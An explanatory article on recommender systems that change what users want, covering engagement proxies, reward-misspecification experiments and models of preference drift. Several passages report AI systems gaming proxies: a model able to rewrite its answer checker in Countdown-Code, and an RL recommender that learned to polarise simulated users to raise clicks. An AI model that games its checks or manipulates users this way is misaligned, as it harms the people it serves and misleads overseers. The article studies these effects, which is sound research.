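# Recommender systems that change what their users want, and the missing fixed objective

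## What recommenders optimise and why tests assume a fixed objective

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders pick the next video on a streaming site, order the posts in a social feed and fill the front page of an online shop. They largely determine what people see on online platforms, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report on feed design by a working group of researchers.

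A recommender system keeps a history of what it has shown a user and how the user responded. From that history it chooses a slate, the set of items that appears on the screen at one time. The user opens an item or scrolls past them all, and the system adds the response to the history before choosing the next slate. Every so often, engineers retrain the underlying model on the accumulated records of many users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the recommender policy as a function that takes all the slates and choices so far and returns the next slate.

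X (2026), formerly Twitter, released an updated version of the code for its For You feed in May 2026, and the accompanying description shows the loop in a working product. The software gathers a user's recent activity and the list of accounts the user follows. It collects candidate posts from those accounts and from the wider network, then drops posts that the user has already seen or that come from muted accounts. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen kinds of response, including a like, a reply, a click, a long look, a block and a report. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for responses such as likes and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. No term in the sum measures whether the user was later glad to have spent the time. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a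 report, a post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. After a further adjustment that keeps one author from filling the feed, the software shows the user the highest-scoring posts.

Engagement is the recorded behaviour, such as likes, clicks, watch time and return visits, that a platform uses as the score to maximise. It is a proxy, meaning a measurable score that stands in for something harder to record, such as whether people value what they get. The thing a proxy stands in for is the true objective. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) lists preferences, values, identity and well-being among the things that clicks, likes, shares and viewing time have to represent, though these are hard to infer from a click.

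There is some sense in using this proxy, though. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, defended it up to a point in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said that ranking by engagement is good at keeping users over the long run, and that there is a pretty good argument that someone who comes back to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. Platforms have also noticed that today's clicks can be a poor guide to what will satisfy a user later, and many now aim at "long-term value". According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), they mostly measure that value by retention or sustained engagement, so the newer target is much the same kind of proxy, measured over a longer period. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to use other data as well, such as user surveys.

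### Rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model for choosing actions in sequence is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. For a recommender, the state includes the user's history, an action is a slate of recommended items, the transition rule covers how the user responds, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next.

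Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy in such a process by trial and error. The program runs a policy, records the rewards, adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely, and repeats. The total it tries to raise is the return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

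Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the factor in front rescales the sum to an average reward per step. At γ = 0 only the next response counts, and a recommender that maximises this is myopic. As γ nears 1, the rewards of many future steps also count, and the recommender is long-horizon. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but in 2022 Carroll and colleagues described a growing trend of training them for long-term engagement by reinforcement learning.

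J takes a policy and a reward function as inputs, so a designer can test for a bad proxy by training a policy on one reward function and then calculating its return under another.

### Measuring the gap when the true reward is known

The experimenter writes down two reward functions at the start. One is the proxy, which the training program receives. The other is the true reward R, which it never receives. When training ends, the experimenter runs the finished policy, scores it on R, and does the same for some reference policy:

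gap = J(reference policy, R) − J(proxy-trained policy, R)

A positive gap means that optimising the proxy produced a worse result than the reference policy, as measured by the true reward R. The reference can be a policy trained directly on R, which approximates the best available result. It can also be a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and then a positive gap means that everyone would have been better off without the optimisation.

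Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used this design in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars share a road with many human drivers. The true reward rises as the total commuting time of all vehicles falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes, but the trained cars raise the average speed by blocking the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramps are stuck. In a second simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules during an epidemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. In a third, it gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

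Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

Laidlaw and colleagues later ran the same three simulations and reported each kind of policy's true return, as a median over five training runs, so we can calculate the difference between them. In all three simulations, a return closer to zero is better.

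| Simulated task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Gap against the base policy | Gap against the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 56.45 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 26.92 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 555.6 |

Each task has its own units, so the rows can't be compared. The choice of reference barely affects the gap for traffic, but changes it by more than half for the epidemic. The quality of a trained reference also depends on how well it was trained. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the true reward scored 8.54, while one they trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the base policy, scored 9.17. This makes the gap negative, most likely because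 the reference fell short of the best possible policy.

Their test on a language model suits the method less well. One model scored the text during training, and a larger, more robust scoring model served as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a reference policy on the larger model, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. So the "true reward" in a test may just be a better proxy. Tasks with exact answers avoid this problem, and newer studies use such tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the program that checks the answer. A model earns the proxy reward when the check passes, which it can arrange by rewriting the check. It earns the true reward, which the experimenters withheld from training, only for a correct solution to the original puzzle.

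### What the subtraction takes for granted

The gap formula contains R twice, and the subtraction makes sense only if R is the same both times. This is easy to accept for traffic, where R doesn't change over time or between policies. A minute of commuting time counts the same before, during and after the autonomous cars' deployment, and whether they block the ramp or keep moving.

Designers of AI systems usually treat human preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption and consider it unrealistic, because people's preferences change and the AI systems they use may contribute to the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls the assumption stationarity and notes that researchers on recommender systems have long studied the problems it causes.

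In an invented example, a user in January values documentaries at 6 and short clips at 2, on a scale of how worthwhile each item is to her. Her feed then fills with clips for several months, and in June she values documentaries at 3 and clips at 7. Whether the clips were better for her than a feed of documentaries depends on which month's values are used. Over 100 items, the documentaries are worth 600 and the clips 200 by January's values, so the clips are worse by 400. By June's values the documentaries are worth 300 and the clips 700, so the clips are better by 400. The items and the clicks are the same in both calculations. Averaging the two sets of values doesn't settle the comparison, because both kinds of item then get 4.5 and the gap is zero.

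The problem is worse when comparing policies. Suppose the clips caused the change, and she would have stayed at 6 and 2 with a feed of documentaries. June's preferences then exist only because the clips were shown. If the experimenter scores each feed by the preferences the user ends up with, the documentaries earn 6 per item and the clips earn 7, so the clips win. This cannot happen in the traffic simulation, because blocking a ramp does not change what drivers prefer.

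Formally, a single reward function can cover changing tastes if the state includes them. The reward for a clip could be 2 in the state "January tastes" and 7 in the state "June tastes". But writing the function this way means deciding that each moment should be judged by the user's tastes at that moment, and the user in January might well disagree. Carroll and colleagues grant that the state can include a person's preferences, but reply that this does not settle what to optimise. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has a family of reward functions instead of one, and an ordinary MDP is the special case in which the family has a single member.

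### Noisy and hidden preferences are a different problem

Preferences are hard to observe, and people click on things they don't care for, so measurements of preferences are noisy. A changed preference is a separate problem from this measurement error, because the remedy for noise doesn't fix it.

Suppose the January user sees a slate with one documentary and one clip. A common assumption, which Carroll and colleagues also make in their simulations, is that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where a small β means erratic choices. With β at 0.5, she opens the documentary about 88% of the time and the clip about 12%. Three clicks could easily give an analyst the wrong idea of her preferences. After ten thousand clicks, the documentary's share would settle near 88%, and an analyst who knows β could use that share to recover the difference of 4 between the two values.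 The errors average out because her values stay the same across all the clicks.

In June her shares are reversed, at about 12% for the documentary and 88% for the clip. An analyst who assumes fixed preferences and pools equal numbers of records from the two months finds an even split and concludes that she values the documentary and the clip equally. More records from each month would only make the analyst surer of this conclusion, which was wrong in both months.

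Hidden preferences are harder to measure than noisy ones, but they still have a true value. Platforms never directly observe what an item is worth to someone, so Carroll and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. A platform can try to estimate a hidden preference by asking people. But suppose it asks this user in January and again in June, and she gives different answers, both honest and exact. Both answers are correct, so a better survey would not resolve the conflict between them.

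All of this assumes that months of clips can change what a person values, which needs evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar feed, in which fast, stimulating content reduces a person's engagement with longer material, but that case is also hypothetical. Do recommendations change what people want, and if so, how? Does maximising engagement favour policies that change it? What have experiments on real people found, and how could anyone tell a new taste from an existing one that the user has only just discovered? If preferences do shift, can designers predict the shifts before releasing a system, and penalise the unwelcome ones without keeping people's preferences fixed? Somebody also has to decide whether January's preferences, June's or some others should count, and what a gap can mean when the objective used to calculate it has changed.

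## How recommendations can change what people want

Several things could have moved the invented user of the previous section from documentaries in January to clips in June. Seeing clips repeatedly might have strengthened a mild liking for them. A recommender that learns from her clicks might have responded to this change by showing her more clips, which shifted her tastes further. She might have needed time to get used to clips before she enjoyed them, and might then tire of them by December. Or she might have adjusted her tastes to a feed that offered little else.

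Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a rule that calculates a person's new preferences from their current preferences and what they see. These rules are assumptions about people, so a proof or simulation based on one can show what would happen if people followed the rule, but not whether they do.

### Reinforcement

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. The user and the item are each a list of numbers, called a vector, and each number might stand for a film genre or theme. Both vectors have length 1. To get the user's liking for the item, written p·v, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Liking runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means indifference. After the user sees item v, the preference vector p becomes

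p + η(p·v)v, rescaled to length 1

The step size η (eta) sets how impressionable the user is. With η = 0.5 and a starting liking of 0.5, the update adds 0.25 of v to p, which raises the liking to 0.75. The new vector has a length of about 1.15, so rescaling lowers the liking to about 0.65. A second showing takes it to 0.79 and a tenth to more than 0.99. A user who starts at −0.5 goes to −0.65 and then −0.79. A user who starts at exactly 0 stays there, because the added term is zero.

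Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly showing a user the same item always ends with their preferences pointing straight at the item or straight away from it. Convergence is fast because 1/(p·v)² − 1, where p·v is the user's liking for the item, shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² at every showing. With η = 0.5, that factor is 2.25, and a user whose liking starts at 0.1 reaches 0.98 after ten showings.

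So a platform that wants users to like what it shows them hardly needs to know their tastes. The total shortfall from the maximum liking of 1, added up over all showings, is about 1.3 for the user who starts at 0.5 and about 4.7 for the one who starts at 0.1, however many showings follow. Choosing the better item at the start reduces this total by only a small, one-time amount. Dean and Morgenstern call this goal "almost trivial" and show that even with noisy feedback, a short trial of one item is enough to decide whether to keep it or switch to an item pointing the other way.

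Earlier work with the same rule found that when a whole population sees the same content, people end up at two opposite poles. With personalised feeds, each user drifts to a nearby item instead. If there are fewer items than users, people who started out different end up alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

Dean and Morgenstern then try to keep the user's preferences close to where they started. Always showing the closest available item fails, because the user drifts towards it and stays there. A random mix of items can work. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's preferences, and the system picks between them by coin toss. Their sideways pulls cancel on average. In this symmetrical case, the method works only if each item is less than 45 degrees from the user's preferences. With items further apart, any small lean towards one of them grows. Dean and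 Morgenstern work out the general condition on the available items and a way to calculate the mix. Their guarantee requires the platform to know the user's initial preferences, and it requires users to become less impressionable over time, since the preferences never settle if impressionability, η, stays constant. They show when reactions to recommendations could reveal the initial preferences in principle, but leave the case of noisy reactions to future work.

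In this model, users don't get bored, and they can't acquire a taste for something they dislike, because seeing it can only make them dislike it more. Only recommendations change users in the model. Dean and Morgenstern suggest relaxing this assumption and the assumption that people's behaviour reveals their true preferences.

### A learning system and a drifting user

In a working product, the recommender also changes, because it learns from the user's responses. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave the user a separate interest score for each item, with no upper or lower limit. In their simulations, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click raises interest by δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. With δ = 0.01, the average change per showing is about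 +0.005 at an interest of 1 (0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01) and about −0.005 at an interest of −1.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate when its distance from the starting point grows without limit. In the weak form, interest keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. This requires only that each showing has some chance of raising interest when it is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. In the strong form, interest moves away and never returns. This also requires that single changes are bounded, and that interest rises at high levels and falls at low levels by at least a fixed amount on average. Both results assume that the platform never stops showing the item.

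The sign of δ matters more than Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulations, δ varies by item between −0.01 and 0.01. When it is positive, a click raises interest, which can describe a growing obsession. When it is negative, a click lowers interest, as if the user has seen enough, so a very interested user drifts back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item runs off to an extreme, but the strong result doesn't cover items with a negative δ.

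Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each choosing 5 items out of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. One picked at random. One was given the user's exact interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. Another was given δ and showed the items with the largest values. The last two were standard learning algorithms that balance trying new items against repeating successful ones. All except the random one soon narrowed to five items. Selecting by δ changed the user's interests fastest, and they say it also collects the most clicks in the long run. The recommender given the user's interests was next fastest, followed by the two learning algorithms and then random selection.

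Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a growing pool of items. However, adding small random errors to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the drift, because the errors led it to items with a larger δ. Only larger errors slowed the drift. A growing pool helps because, if the pool is fixed or grows too slowly, the platform has to show at least one item an unlimited number of times. In their tests, random selection and the learning algorithm that always tries unseen items first both stopped the drift even when the pool grew with the square root of time. The other learning algorithm needed linear growth. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user drifted at every growth rate.

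Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that in this model, liking one item reveals nothing about similar ones, though real recommenders rely on exactly that. Their own model, built by a team mostly from Facebook, gives the user and the items vectors, as in Dean and Morgenstern, but without fixing the lengths. The recommender estimates the user's vector, and the score s is that estimate multiplied by the item's vector. The predicted chance of a like is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The true chance is

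σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

γ, between 0 and 1, is how sensitive the user is, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1 (it equals 1 − σ(s) when s is positive and σ(s) when s is negative). The function r is largest at a score of about 0.7 and shrinks at higher scores, since people with firm opinions have less room to change. Suppose s = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is about 79%. Because the user likes more items than predicted, the system raises the score. The formula then gives a new true chance, which is again above the prediction.

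Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles if the items vary along every dimension of the vectors. It stays unchanged only for a user who starts with no preferences, and from any other start the estimated vector gets longer at every step. The proof depends heavily on how they define drift. Their formula makes the user's real taste depend on the system's current estimate, so raising the estimate for an item changes how much she likes it, even if she has never seen it. If her taste instead shifted by a fixed amount from where it began, the system's estimate would converge to it.

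In simulations, even when problematic content made up only 0.1% of the items, users who leaned towards it became increasingly likely to see it. Ordinary items that resembled it led these users towards it. Removing such content from the whole platform therefore slows the effect but doesn't end it. The other remedy is to adjust each user's estimated preferences more slowly or lower the scores of one kind of content for that user.

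Facebook tried the second version on its video recommender. For users whose videos had averaged over 25% borderline nudity for a week, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. After three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group, the treated users were seeing less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions had risen by up to 2%. (Facebook (2021) left out the "up to" in its summary of the research.) The rise is hard to reconcile with the model, in which these users should have come to like the videos more and more. The users may have been tired of the videos or never have liked them much. The test didn't measure preferences, so we can't tell which.

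Feedback between users and a system can also change the content itself. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a generator whose developers retrain it on the outputs that users pick, while the users' preferences shift towards what they pick. The generator can end up producing a single output, with users' preferences fixed on that output's features. Giving users more options at each step speeds this up, because their choices become more selective.

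### Boredom and acquired taste

In all of these models except the negative-δ case, a liked item stays liked, but most people have played a favourite song until they couldn't stand it. Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, a summary of his 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, starts from the older economic idea that people enjoy a kind of music or film more as they experience more of it, and adds that too much exposure makes it stale. Enjoyment therefore rises with familiarity and then falls, in an inverted U.

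An invented version with numbers shows how this works. Each play of a song adds 1 to a listener's familiarity F, which also fades by a tenth every round:

new F = 0.9 × F + 1 if the song plays, or 0.9 × F if it doesn't

enjoyment = F × (8 − F) / 4

At first F is 0 and she gets no enjoyment from the song. Her enjoyment is 1.75 on the second play and 2.9 on the third, and it peaks at 4.0 on the sixth. By the eleventh play it is down to 2.4, and on the seventeenth she would rather hear silence. If the platform then drops the song for seven rounds, F falls from 8.1 to 3.9, and she enjoys the song as much as she did on the sixth play.

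Now suppose the platform has another song that she reliably enjoys at 3, and it tests the new one for three plays. The new song averages 1.55, so the platform drops it, although it would have averaged 3.8 over plays four to eight. Knight argues that a platform can understand the effect of familiarity perfectly and still make this mistake if its tests run for weeks or months and tastes take years to form. He thinks a platform running an engagement test in 1978 would have dropped hip-hop.

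A platform with the wrong causal model treats enjoyment as a fixed quality of the song and ignores how its own past plays affected the score. When an overplayed song scores badly, the platform lowers its estimate of the song's quality, although listeners only needed a break from it. Its predictions can still be accurate, because it predicts that listeners will tire quickly of whatever it promotes and then promotes songs in a way that tires them. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a result that Knight calls straddling, in which the algorithm alternates between a good item it has overused and a poor one it shows just often enough to confirm is poor. In the model, this kind of algorithm eventually stops exploring.

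A recommender that sometimes picks the "wrong" item can therefore help people by giving them a break from their favourites and a chance to come to like unfamiliar items. In Knight's model, listeners' long-run welfare rises with moderate prediction error and falls again when there is too much. Dolan reports that Knight checked the proofs with a thousand simulated trials and recruited no participants, but older psychological research on novelty and pleasure, which Knight cites, supports the shape of the curve. His conclusions depend just as much on how long tastes take to form, which is harder to establish. If people got used to a new style within a week, an ordinary test would detect it.

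Engineers already build products around user fatigue. *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) presents algorithms that learn how often each user will tolerate each item and space out the repeats. At YouTube, the method in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu et al., 2026) raised the share of watch time going to novel videos while total watch time held steady. The YouTube result fits Knight's account, but it would also fit if users never cared much which videos they got.

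### Preferences partly chosen for convenience

Some economists treat a change in preferences as something like a decision, where the new preference is often the solution to a maximisation problem. Dean and Morgenstern cite *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, as recent work in this literature. Liking what is easy to get has advantages, so a person may drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold.

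A toy version, much simpler than the published theory, has the user settle on the value c for clips that makes this as large as possible:

s × c − (c − c₀)² / (2k)

Here s is the share of her feed that she expects to be clips, c₀ is the value she would give them if convenience played no part, and k is how easily she adapts. The first term is the benefit of liking what she expects to get, and the second is the penalty for moving away from her own taste. Her best choice is c = c₀ + k × s. With c₀ = 2 and k = 5, she values clips at 3 if she expects them to make up a fifth of her feed, and at 6.5 if she expects nine tenths.

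This loop can settle. If the platform sets the share of clips at a tenth of the value she gives them, then c = 2 + 5 × c/10, which gives c = 4 and a feed that is 40% clips. If she adapted twice as easily, with k = 10, her feed would end up all clips. The model's weak point is c₀, which nobody can observe. If years of clips change c₀ too, the model has no original taste for her to return to.

### Telling the models apart

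Each model predicts something different for a single user and a single kind of item.

| Model | Repeating something she mildly likes | Repeating something she mildly dislikes | After a long break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Liking climbs to the maximum | Dislike deepens | No change |
| Learning loop (Jiang and colleagues, positive δ) | Interest usually grows without limit | Interest usually falls without limit | No change |
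| Familiarity | Enjoyment rises, then falls | Enjoyment may rise at first | An overplayed item recovers |
| Chosen preferences | Value rises with its share of the feed, then stops | Same | Value falls back once she expects less of it |

Reinforcement and the learning loop predict that users' tastes will narrow to a few items and stay there. In the familiarity model, the platform can still narrow its recommendations, but users get bored as it does. With chosen preferences, tastes adapt to the options offered, so a broad feed would broaden them.

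The most useful data would come from people who start out disliking something. If they see it repeatedly and rate it each time, reinforcement predicts that their ratings will fall, while the other two single-user rules allow ratings to rise. Having people rate it again after a break would distinguish fatigue from a lasting change. To test for chosen preferences, a researcher could tell people what their feed will contain next month and ask for ratings before it arrives, since only the chosen-preferences model predicts a change before people have seen the content.

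*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) derives testable predictions from two other possible mechanisms of reinforcement, both drawn from psychology. Under mere exposure, seeing an item is enough to make people like it more. Under operant conditioning, the shift in preference depends on surprise, the difference between the user's engagement with an item and what they had come to expect. As expectations come to match engagement, surprise falls to zero and this effect stops. An experimenter could distinguish the two mechanisms by showing items to two groups the same number of times but giving the groups different expectations.

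Ordinary click logs are poor evidence of whether recommendations change what people want, because the recommender chose what to show based on past clicks. If someone sees more clips and likes clips more, her tastes may have changed, or the system may have identified what she already liked. Random assignment solves the selection part of the problem. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* randomised film by film for each user. It also asked users what they believed about films they hadn't seen, to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of information.

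All of these models assume that people watch only what the feed shows them, but exposure outside the platform matters too. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated audits, which blindly follow recommendations, end up at more extreme content, while studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes, such as other websites. A researcher who had only the feed's records would attribute to the recommender changes that began elsewhere.

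The remaining obstacle is how long experiments must run. A test like Facebook's three-week trial could detect fast reinforcement, but if Knight is right about tastes, it would capture only a small part of the curve. Dolan points out that a platform would have to run an experiment for years to observe a full cycle of familiarity, which is rarely practical.

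## Why maximising engagement can reward changing the user

In the models above, people's tastes can follow what a recommender shows them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm trained to maximise click-through does better by changing users' tastes to make them more predictable than by finding items they already like, because the platform can then show them items they are likely to click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

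Russell's argument skips two steps. First, a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing, so the platform benefits only if the user is also very likely to click on at least one kind of item. Second, training a myopic system won't favour a slate that loses a click now and gains several later, so Russell's claim holds only if later clicks count towards the score.

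*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a blog post responding to the book, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system must change users' preferences but doubts that current systems do. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be lost among random noise and the much larger gain from matching items to people's present tastes. It also distinguishes changing preferences from providing information. Someone who clicks on more videos from a YouTube channel after a system introduces her to it may want the same things as before and now know where to find them. The post ends with a request for empirical evidence from readers.

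### Hidden incentives

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by improving its model or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing its users' interests or by changing who uses the site. On a hypothetical site where all users are equally active, a system might predict clicks with 90% accuracy for half of them and 50% for the other half, averaging 70%. If the less predictable half leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, although the model is no better and nobody's tastes have changed.

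Such shifts can be welcome. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes its own data, which is the purpose of the alarm.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden when the learning algorithm would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed when it would. Even where reshaping users would raise its long-run accuracy, a next-click recommender may never learn to do so, because its training never covers the long run. This protection comes from the training method, so an engineer who changes the method can remove it by accident.

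One test of this idea uses a deliberately tiny problem in which a program chooses at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, while cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. Always cooperating averages 0 per step and always defecting averages −0.5, but a program trained only on the current step's reward should defect. Cooperating represents investing in a user, since it gives up some reward now for more later.

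Ordinary training almost always produced the expected defection. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program at the same time, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to the settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward function hadn't changed, and each program still trained on immediate reward alone. But the selection rounds compared programs after several steps, when those that had cooperated were already benefiting from it.

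Programs also learned to cooperate when selection took place after every step, which a longer time scale can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that cooperating tends to coincide with high rewards because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too. To check, they used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation, with the discount factor γ set to 0 and no selection rounds. In three of five runs the program still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, so setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

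Krueger and colleagues' content recommendation experiment has several types of user and several types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click on and puts one article at the top of the page. Visitors become more interested in that article's topic, and how much the article interests them affects how likely they are to return. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders per population, a selection round every 10 steps and accuracy as the score.

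Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the site. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Below 60% accuracy, the recommenders trained with selection caused less change than the others at the same accuracy, and above 60% they caused more, which suggests that only fairly strong learners find the incentive. The experimenters built drift into the environment, so its presence alone proves nothing, but changing the training method increased it while the goal stayed the same.

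The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains the programs in parallel and moves each one to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program invests in its environment, the next program there gets the benefit. In the tiny problems, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although with 10 programs and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the content recommendation experiment.

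Ordinary product development resembles population-based training in that engineers try several versions of a recommender, keep the one with the best engagement figures after a few weeks and build the next version from it. Even if each version only predicts the next click, this selection could favour one that makes users easier to please. The comparison extrapolates from a toy experiment, and choosing among a few versions every month is much weaker selection than replacing a fifth of the population every ten steps.

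### From recommendations through opinions to clicks

Platforms can also deliberately optimise for future clicks by training with reinforcement learning. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used a causal influence diagram to analyse what this training rewards. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for other variables.

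In the simplest diagram, a recommendation affects the state, here the user's history, and the state determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show that this diagram is incomplete. Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their histories are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for the user's hidden opinions, with an arrow to the next state. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, since what people read can change their minds.

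These two arrows complete a new path from decision to reward:

recommendation → hidden opinions → later clicks → reward

A variable on such a path has an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the system's decision can change its reward by changing that variable. If some change in opinions would also raise the reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable. They say a system has learned to exploit user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Path-specific objectives, proposed by other researchers, are meant to keep reward gained through such a path from shaping the system's behaviour.

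Researchers already had remedies for a similar problem, reward tampering, in which an agent raises its score by altering its own reward function. With a recommender, the reward function stays the same, but the user, who is part of the system's environment, changes. Three of the known remedies assume that the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state the agent observes. A recommender violates this assumption because its state is a record of clicks, which depend on the user's hidden opinions. Without the clicks in its state, the system could not learn how its recommendations affect later reward.

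Engineers could in principle adapt another remedy, in which they first model a user's preferences and then reward the system for the engagement this model predicts instead of the engagement it actually gets. But if the user later becomes interested in politics on her own, the model will still predict that political articles bore her, and the system will keep withholding them. Updating the model from her clicks would fix this, but it would also let the system's own influence back into the model. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no quick fix until researchers better understand how preferences change without the system's influence.

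Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. In that order, the probabilities are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) for a strong left-winger, (0.3, 0.25, 0.1) for a moderate one and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) for a centrist, with mirror images for right-wingers. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on her own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The system's state holds only the number of articles shown and clicked from each source.

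The recommender learned by Q-learning and was tested for 10,000 rounds on each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter recommending left-wing and centrist articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to users who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users, while the centrist, whose click probabilities it couldn't shift, mostly got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training population.

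Changing a user's preferences can increase total clicks. A strong left-winger who sees only left-wing articles clicks on 12 out of 30 on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise her click rate to the cap of 0.75 (the eight is an invented figure). The system then gets an average of 0.8 clicks from those eight articles and 16.5 from the other 22, for a total of 17.3 instead of 12.

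In the simulation, the advantage seems to have been small. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though one that did not aim to polarise did about as well. The result also supports the blog post's scepticism. If tampering adds little reward in a clean simulation with a built-in way to change users, it may be hard to learn from the noisy records of a real platform.

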